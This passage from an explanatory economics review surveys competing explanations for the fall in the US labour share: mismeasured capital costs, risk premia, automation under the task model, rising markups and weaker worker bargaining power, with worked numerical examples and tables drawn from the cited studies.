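Some of the measured profit may be a return on capital that the statistics leave out, such as brands, staff training and the way a firm organises its work, but adding existing estimates of these assets explains only about one point of the 13.5-point increase. Barkai also simulated a large number of hypothetical assets, and none could explain the whole increase. Those that explained at least half required missing capital worth 22 trillion dollars or more in 2014, over 50 per cent more than all the capital in the official accounts. The missing capital also had to lose no more than 10 per cent of its value each year, whereas researchers estimate that training, brands and similar assets lose about 44 per cent.

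Barkai also finds, without using capital data, that labour shares fell more in industries where a few firms gained a larger part of the market. The relationship is large enough to account for most of the overall decline. But it is a correlation across industries, so it has the same limits as the industry evidence on automation.

The profit share starts at −5.6 per cent in 1984, which means that the average corporation didn't earn enough to cover the cost of its capital. That is possible for a while, but the method may also overstate capital costs when interest rates are unusually high, as they were in the early 1980s. If so, some of the later rise in the measured profit share occurred only because that error shrank.

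### Three readings of factorless income

Karabarbounis and Neiman pursued this doubt by extending the calculation back to the 1960s. *What to do with missing payments to factors of production* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2018) summarises the results, which appeared in full in 2019. Factorless income, the part left over after wages and estimated payments for capital, was already high as a share of US income in the 1960s and 1970s. It collapsed around 1980 and then slowly recovered to slightly below its old level. A study that starts in the early 1980s covers only the recovery.

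Karabarbounis and Neiman test three explanations for factorless income, and they find the explanation that it is all profit the least convincing. It implies that firms were about as profitable in the 1960s as in the 2010s, although the labour share was much higher in the 1960s. Firm-level estimates by Jan De Loecker and Jan Eeckhout (2017) don't fit this pattern either, because they show markups roughly flat before 1980. The estimated profit share also moves almost one for one with the interest rate, in the opposite direction. Market power gives no reason to expect this, but an error in the estimated cost of capital would produce it automatically. Finally, the profit explanation requires labour productivity to fluctuate implausibly from one period to the next.

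The second explanation is unmeasured capital. A path of unrecorded investment, usually worth only a few per cent of GDP, can account for all the changes in factorless income, and it makes the implied path of technology much smoother. But the unrecorded capital stock has to be implausibly large at the beginning of the period, before firms are supposed to have shifted towards software, brands and other intangible assets.

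The remaining possibility is that researchers have the wrong rental rate. Most estimates start from the yield on government bonds, but a firm deciding whether to buy a machine also considers risk, the difficulty of borrowing and the cost of changing its plans. Karabarbounis and Neiman calculate the cost of funds that would have kept factorless income constant. Unlike bond yields, this cost doesn't fall after 1980. They find this explanation the most promising because it implies the most natural path for technology. It is also the hardest to confirm, since they infer the cost of funds by assuming that the explanation is true, and the inferred cost for 1960 is a record high that nobody has explained.

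Their ranking is the same whether σ is 1.25 or 0.75. Grossman and Oberfield read the paper as finding that none of the three is fully satisfactory and that mismeasurement is closest to the truth. They also cite Harper and colleagues (1989), who compared several ways of estimating the rental rate and judged market interest rates the least attractive.

If the rental rate really stayed flat, the return on capital and the falling labour share are much easier to reconcile with automation. In that case, capital's true share rose as labour's fell while R stayed roughly constant, as the task model predicts for the long run. If factorless income is instead profit, a large part of the fall in the labour share needs a different explanation.

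### How the risk premium changes the answer

The disagreement is largely about the risk premium, the extra return that investors require for owning a business instead of a safe bond. Barkai assumes that shareholders always require five percentage points more than the yield on ten-year government bonds, so the cost of equity falls exactly as much as the bond yield. If the premium rose over the period, the cost of capital fell less, and profits grew less, than Barkai estimates.

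If investors required a much lower return on shares than they used to, they would pay much more for the same earnings. Caballero and colleagues note that the earnings yield, a company's earnings divided by its share price, fell at first but then stabilised while safe rates kept declining. This suggests that the premium investors require for holding shares rose.

Farhi and Gourio turn the idea into an estimate. In their model, the return that shareholders require equals the dividend yield plus the growth rate of dividends (the Gordon growth formula). The dividend yield fell only from 2.4 to 2.0 per cent between their two periods, and growth slowed. They infer that the required return fell by about one point, from 5.9 to 4.9 per cent, while the safe rate fell by three. The risk premium must therefore have risen by about two points.

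They then divide corporate income three times, changing only the treatment of risk. Labour's share falls from 70.1 to 66.0 per cent in every row:

| Assumption about the cost of funds | Capital share | Profit share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal to the safe rate | 15.8% → 9.2% | 14.1% → 24.8% |
| Inferred from share prices | 22.6% → 21.2% | 7.3% → 12.8% |
| High enough to eliminate profit | 29.9% → 34.0% | 0% → 0% |

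The same data can show the capital share falling by two fifths, barely changing or rising by 14 per cent. Farhi and Gourio reject the first row partly because such a low cost of funds would make the value of firms infinite, and the last because it requires a premium on safe assets of more than ten points. In their preferred version, higher profits and higher risk each explain about half of the wider gap between the return on capital and the safe rate. Allowing for unmeasured intangible capital further reduces the role of profits but not that of risk.

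Farhi and Gourio find that the profit share rises by 5.5 points, while Barkai finds a rise of 13.5 points. Barkai compares the two ends of a thirty-year trend, whereas Farhi and Gourio compare averages for periods centred about sixteen years apart. Over sixteen years, Barkai's trend would add roughly seven points, so the two estimates are closer than they first appear.

Economists still disagree about whether the premium rose. Barkai cites four studies, based on stock returns, dividends or option prices, that find it has been constant or falling since the 1980s. Even if it had risen by three points, Barkai's profit share would still have grown by 10 points, compared with 15.4 without that rise (the baseline is higher here because Barkai measures the premium against one-year bonds). Farhi and Gourio's estimate isn't very precise, because it depends on a change in the ratio of share prices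 to dividends that is smaller than its standard error. Their model also implies that share prices rose from about 18 to 26 times earnings, but the actual ratio for large American companies stayed near 18.

Farhi and Gourio conclude that technology did little to raise capital's share. That conclusion depends on their Cobb–Douglas production function, in which σ is one and cheaper capital can't change capital's share of costs. They estimate this share at 24.4 per cent in the first period and 24.3 in the second, and take its stability to mean that technology didn't shift from labour towards capital.

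In the model, the cost of using a unit of capital fell by about a quarter relative to the overall cost of production, because investors required a lower return and capital goods became cheaper. If σ is lower, at 0.6, this fall alone would have reduced capital's share of costs from 24.4 to about 21.7 per cent. For the share to stay where it was, machines must have taken over about 12 per cent more tasks. Without that automation, the labour share in the second period would have been about 68 per cent instead of 66.

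On this rough calculation, rising profits and automation both lowered the labour share, while cheaper capital raised it. Automation would have had a smaller effect if the price of capital goods fell by less than assumed in the model.

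## Explanations that fit both a lower labour share and high returns

The simplest task model predicts only a temporary rise in the return on capital, but US returns have stayed high or risen for decades while safe interest rates have fallen. Some economists therefore change the automation account's assumptions about savers. Others attribute part of the fall in the labour share to firms' power over customers or workers.

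### Savers who require a higher return

Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, drop the assumption that savers supply any amount of capital at a fixed return. In their model, households build up wealth out of their wages, but each year a few of them lose all of it. An owner might leave a fortune to heirs who spend it, for example, or invest in a business that fails. Other households have to save enough to replace the lost wealth, and they do so only if the return is higher than their discount rate, the rate at which they value income now over income later. In the version without economic growth, the long-run return is:

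return on wealth = discount rate + p × e × net capital share

Here p is the fraction of households that lose their wealth each year, and e measures how strongly households prefer steady consumption to consumption that rises over time. The net capital share is capital's share of income after depreciation. Automation increases this share, so households have to hold more wealth relative to their wages. They will save faster to build up that wealth only if the return is permanently higher.

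Moll and colleagues set p at 4.5 per cent and e at 2, so each extra percentage point of net capital share raises the return by 0.09 points. They assume that automation caused the whole rise in capital's share of US income before depreciation, from 34.5 per cent in 1980 to 42.8 per cent in 2014. Their figures imply that the net share rose from about 23 to 31 per cent, which raises the return on wealth from 6.5 to 7.2 per cent in their model. The capital–output ratio rises by about 15 per cent, but would rise by about 25 per cent if the return stayed fixed.

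This helps explain the weak investment that the simplest model can't. It also doesn't require savers to be very unresponsive to returns. In the calibration, raising the return by one percentage point eventually increases the supply of capital by about 50 per cent.

The higher return comes partly at workers' expense, because the productivity gain from automation no longer all goes to wages. It is divided as follows:

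% productivity gain = labour share × % change in wage + capital share × % change in R

Moll and colleagues put the productivity gain at 2.5 per cent and find that the average wage falls by about 1 per cent in the long run. They attribute the fall to a rise in the rental rate R of about one percentage point, or nearly 10 per cent, which would more than absorb the gain. But if R rises by only 0.7 points, as the return does, the same formula gives a slight rise in the average wage. It is safer to conclude that average wages hardly change.

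The model can also explain some of the gap between the return on capital and safe interest rates. In an extended version, only 6.6 per cent of households can invest in businesses, and each bears the risk of its own investments. As capital becomes more important, these investors take on more risk and require a larger premium. Under the model's calibration, the premium rises by approximately 0.18 points for each one-point rise in the net capital share, or a little over one point for the whole period. The actual gap grew by about three points or more. Automation also raises the safe rate slightly in the model, so the fall in safe rates must have another cause, such as slower growth or a greater desire to save.

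Moll and colleagues find that three measures of the return on US business capital rose by one to two points between 1970 and 2020. The rise fits their account but doesn't show that automation caused it, because their calibration assumes that automation caused the entire fall in the labour share. They note that higher markups or lower taxes on capital would also raise returns. They also acknowledge that automation could increase the supply of savings by moving income towards people who save more, which would hold the return down.

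### Automating jobs that pay above the market wage

Some workers earn more than they could elsewhere, perhaps because of a union contract or because the employer pays extra to motivate them. Economists call the difference a rent, which is unrelated to the rental rate of capital. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) adds such rents to the task model and shows that firms have a stronger incentive to automate the jobs that pay rents.

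Suppose a worker earns 27 an hour but could earn only 20 elsewhere, and a machine can do the job for 25. The firm saves 2 an hour by buying the machine, while the worker loses 7 by changing jobs. The economy is worse off by 5, because it spends 25 on the machine to free an hour of work worth only 20 elsewhere.

To estimate how often this happens, Acemoglu and Restrepo compare 500 groups of US workers between 1980 and 2016. Groups more exposed to automation moved out of jobs with high rents. Acemoglu and Restrepo measure these rents by pay differences between industries and occupations, by the pay workers lose after a layoff, and by how rarely people quit. Their central estimate is that the lost jobs paid about 35 per cent more than the workers' alternatives. Automation reduced costs enough to raise productivity by 3 per cent, but the loss of these jobs cancelled 60 to 90 per cent of that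 gain.

The labour share fell more in industries where workers earned high rents, meaning pay above what they could earn elsewhere, as one would expect if firms automate their most overpaid work first. If the automated jobs pay 35 per cent more than the firm's average, automating a tenth of its workers' hours cuts its wage bill by 13.5 per cent.

None of this explains high returns. In the model, firms can buy machines at a constant cost, so the owners of machines earn nothing extra. The rents that workers lose become lower prices or waste. Rents worsen the outlook for wages if the return rises for the reason Moll and colleagues give. With a productivity gain of 1.3 per cent, the top of Acemoglu and Restrepo's range, and a rise in R from 11.5 to 12.2 per cent, the formula above implies that the average wage falls by about 1.2 per cent.

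### Higher markups

A firm that can charge more than its costs has less of its revenue left for labour and for capital. To see why, suppose the firm hires labour for one more hour. The cost of an extra unit of output is the wage divided by what that hour produces, and the price is this cost times the markup, μ. Multiplying out gives the condition that Grossman and Oberfield use, with an equivalent one for capital:

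labour share = ε_L ÷ μ

capital share = ε_K ÷ μ

ε_L is the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses one per cent more labour, and ε_K is the equivalent for capital. If doubling both inputs doubles output, ε_L and ε_K add up to one, and the profit share is 1 − 1/μ.

Suppose ε_L is 0.65 and ε_K is 0.35. Without a markup, labour receives 65 per cent of income and capital 35 per cent. If the markup rises to 8.3 per cent, labour's share falls to 60 per cent and capital's to 32.3 per cent, leaving 7.7 per cent as profit. If capital costs 15 per cent of its value per year, including 10 per cent for depreciation, counting this profit as capital income raises the measured return from 5 to 8.6 per cent.

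The best-known account of why markups might have risen is the "superstar firm" theory of Autor and colleagues (2020). It holds that large firms' customers are less sensitive to price, so these firms charge higher markups and have lower labour shares. According to Grossman and Oberfield, the labour share fell more in industries where sales became more concentrated in a few firms, and those industries also had faster productivity growth and a larger increase in patents.

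The aggregate labour share can fall without any firm changing its markup if firms with high markups become a larger part of the economy. If small firms charge 10 per cent over cost and large firms 25 per cent, their labour shares are 59 and 52 per cent. When large firms grow from 30 to 50 per cent of the economy, the overall share falls by 1.4 points. This shift can't fully explain the decline in manufacturing, because Kehrig and Vincent found that the decline there came from plants whose own labour share fell as they grew.

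Concentration isn't a reliable sign of market power, though. If customers find it easier to compare products, weak firms close and the survivors grow, so concentration rises even as competition gets stronger. Measured concentration also depends on how researchers define a market. Grossman and Oberfield cite Benkard and colleagues (2021), who grouped products that consumers regard as alternatives and found that US concentration had been falling since 1994. Jacobo adds that concentration and profitability moved in opposite directions from the 1950s to the late 1970s, and rose together only after about 1982.

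Direct estimates of markups are just as contentious. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020) estimate that the average US markup rose from 21 per cent in 1980 to 61 per cent in 2016, with nearly all of the increase at firms whose markups were already high. If these estimates were right and production methods had not changed, the labour share would have fallen from 65 to 49 per cent, which is more than it actually fell.

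The method calculates a markup by dividing an estimate of how strongly output responds to an input by that input's share of revenue. De Loecker and colleagues used the cost of goods sold as the input, which combines materials with some labour. According to Grossman and Oberfield, James Traina (2018) found a much smaller rise in markups after adding spending on marketing and management. Devesh Raval (2020) found that markups calculated from labour and from materials had opposite trends, although a firm has only one markup.

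Automation could explain that contradiction. Suppose machines take over tasks, so that ε_L and the labour share both fall from 0.65 to 0.60 while the markup stays at zero. A researcher who assumes ε_L is still 0.65 will calculate a markup of 8.3 per cent. De Loecker and colleagues let production methods change over time but assume that large and small firms in an industry use the same methods. If large firms automated more, their method would show rising markups at those firms even if the firms had not raised prices relative to cost.

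### Workers with less bargaining power

Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers (2020) argue that American workers used to receive part of their employers' profits as higher pay, known as labour rents, and that owners now keep more of this money. Union membership fell from about a third of private-sector workers in the 1950s to 6 per cent in 2019. Stansbury and Summers find that labour shares are higher in the states and industries where workers earn larger rents.

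Stansbury and Summers think technology has trouble explaining profitability and unemployment over the postwar period. Higher profits from automation should attract investment until the return falls, whereas a loss of workers' bargaining power moves money directly from workers to owners and gives firms no particular reason to invest. They add that a gap between wages and what workers produce could come from either monopoly or workers' weak bargaining power, so the pricing condition alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

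Unions have declined enough to matter for the labour share. When unions were at their height, their members earned roughly 20 per cent more than similar workers. If a third of workers received this premium, it made up about four points of a labour share of 65 per cent. With 6 per cent of workers in unions, it would make up less than one point. This rough calculation ignores any effect on employment, as well as employers who match union pay to keep unions away.

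The evidence that unions affect the labour share goes beyond a simple correlation. Grossman and Oberfield describe work by Henry Farber and colleagues (2018), who used the legalisation of union organising in 1935 and wartime support for unions from 1942 as sources of change in union membership that were unrelated to conditions in each state. Labour shares rose where these policies increased membership.

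When a union sets the wage and the firm then decides how many people to employ, the theory requires σ to be below one, because otherwise a higher wage doesn't raise the labour share. Most estimates of σ are below one, whereas the theory of cheaper capital requires it to be above one. If unions and firms bargain over employment as well, they can divide the profit whatever the value of σ.

Timing is a more serious problem. Union membership was already falling quickly in the late 1970s, but most of the drop in the labour share came after 2000. There is also no good evidence that employers gained power because workers had fewer firms to choose from. Several studies cited by Grossman and Oberfield find that employment has become less concentrated within local labour markets.

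The table compares ways of lowering the labour share from 65 to 60 per cent. In each case the return is initially 5 per cent, depreciation is 10 per cent and owners earn no pure profit. In the row on bargaining power, 5 of the 65 points are rents that workers lose to owners. The last row assumes that σ is one.

| Cause | Measured return | Change in capital ÷ output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automation, savers accept the same return | 5.0% | +14% |
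| Automation, savers require 0.7 points more | 5.7% | +9% |
| Higher markups | 8.6% | −8% |
| Less bargaining power | 7.1% | none |
| Higher markups, investors require 2 points less | 6.1% | +7% |

In Farhi and Gourio's data, the capital–output ratio rose by 7 per cent and the return rose by 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on the measure. Higher markups alone don't fit these figures, because firms with more market power produce less and need less capital. But the second and last rows of the table are both close to the data. Economists therefore can't tell from returns and the capital stock whether automation or markups lowered the labour share unless they also know what return investors require.

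### Weighing the causes together

Jacobo tries to separate technology from bargaining power by putting both in one model. It combines the task model with a labour market in which firms and workers search for each other and bargain over pay. The labour share is:

labour share = labour's share of costs ÷ (1 + profit rate on costs)

Automation reduces labour's share of costs, while a loss of bargaining power among workers raises the profit rate. Jacobo simulates the postwar US economy three times, changing only technology, then only labour institutions, then both. The institutions include union membership, the value of being out of work, and how easily firms can find someone willing to work for less.

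Changes in technology alone or in institutions alone can reproduce the path of the labour share, though each matches a different official measure of it. Profitability and the capital–output ratio distinguish the two explanations better. With only the technological changes, the model misses the fall in profitability before the 1980s and its later recovery. With only the institutional changes, it roughly matches profitability, though it understates the earlier fall, and it does not match the capital–output ratio. Jacobo concludes that worker power was probably the most important change overall, but that automation still mattered for the labour share and the capital stock. The results are similar whether σ is 0.6 or 1.2.

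Some of this agreement is built in. Jacobo calculates the extent of automation from the capital–output ratio, so the model must match that ratio once automation varies. Jacobo also sets workers' bargaining position to match a measure of unemployment. The results have some outside support, since the automation series resembles one based on patents, and the estimated power of workers rises and falls with union membership and the minimum wage.

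A larger concern is that Jacobo treats the entire return on capital as a surplus that firms win in bargaining, and none of it as a cost of attracting investors. The cost of funds can therefore explain less of firms' profitability. If investors came to require a larger risk premium, as Farhi and Gourio believe they did, the higher return could wrongly appear in the model as a decline in workers' bargaining power.

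Bergholt, Furlanetto and Maffei-Faccioli (2022) give automation a bigger role. They use US time series to compare it with cheaper investment goods, firms' market power and workers' bargaining power. To tell these causes apart, they use a model's predictions about whether each raises or lowers variables such as output, wages and profits. They find automation was the main cause of the long-run decline, and rising markups contributed to the faster fall of recent decades. Jacobo's simulations also show automation lowering the labour share in the mid-1970s and early 2000s.

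The two studies reach different conclusions about which cause was largest. Both infer automation and bargaining power from economy-wide data rather than measuring them directly, so their rankings of the causes depend on their models. In both studies, no single cause accounts for all the data.

### Why the contributions can't be added up

According to Grossman and Oberfield, the published estimates add up to three or four times the actual fall in the labour share, partly because many of the proposed causes are effects of something else.

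Suppose an economy has two industries of equal size. New software lets the largest firms in one of them automate and take business from their rivals, and that industry's labour share falls by ten points. The other industry doesn't change, so the overall share falls by five points. A researcher who compares the industries by how much they automated will attribute the whole fall to automation, while one who compares them by concentration will attribute it all to market power. Both have measured a real relationship, but adding their estimates together would count the same five points twice.

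Grossman and Oberfield consider technology and market power compatible explanations. If new technology mostly benefits large firms, it changes how they produce and also gives them more power over prices.

Technology may also have weakened workers' bargaining power. Grossman and Oberfield cite a theory by Acemoglu, Aghion and Violante (2001) in which new technology raises what skilled workers can earn on their own, so they have less reason to stay in a union with unskilled colleagues. The threat of moving work abroad can also weaken unions. A study's estimate of the effect of union decline would then include part of the effect of automation or offshoring.

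The effect of bargaining power on automation is harder to predict. Thomas Holmes and colleagues (2012) suggest that unions keep out machines that would replace their members, so weaker unions would lead to more automation. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, however, high pay makes a job worth automating, so firms have less reason to replace workers who have lost their rents. Jacobo's model has a similar result, since cheaper labour can make machines not worth using. A loss of bargaining power could therefore speed up automation or slow it down, depending on which effect is stronger.

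The effects of everything that lowered the labour share could correctly add up to more than the fall itself, because other changes pushed the share up. Cheaper capital was one of them if σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is below one. Suppose it raised the share by four points, but the share still fell by six. The causes of the decline must then add up to ten points.

Researchers have had less reason to look for these opposing forces. Grossman and Oberfield suspect that economists who set out to explain a decline pursued the ideas that predicted one and dropped those that predicted a rise. If so, the literature has too many explanations of the fall and too few estimates of the forces that held the labour share up.
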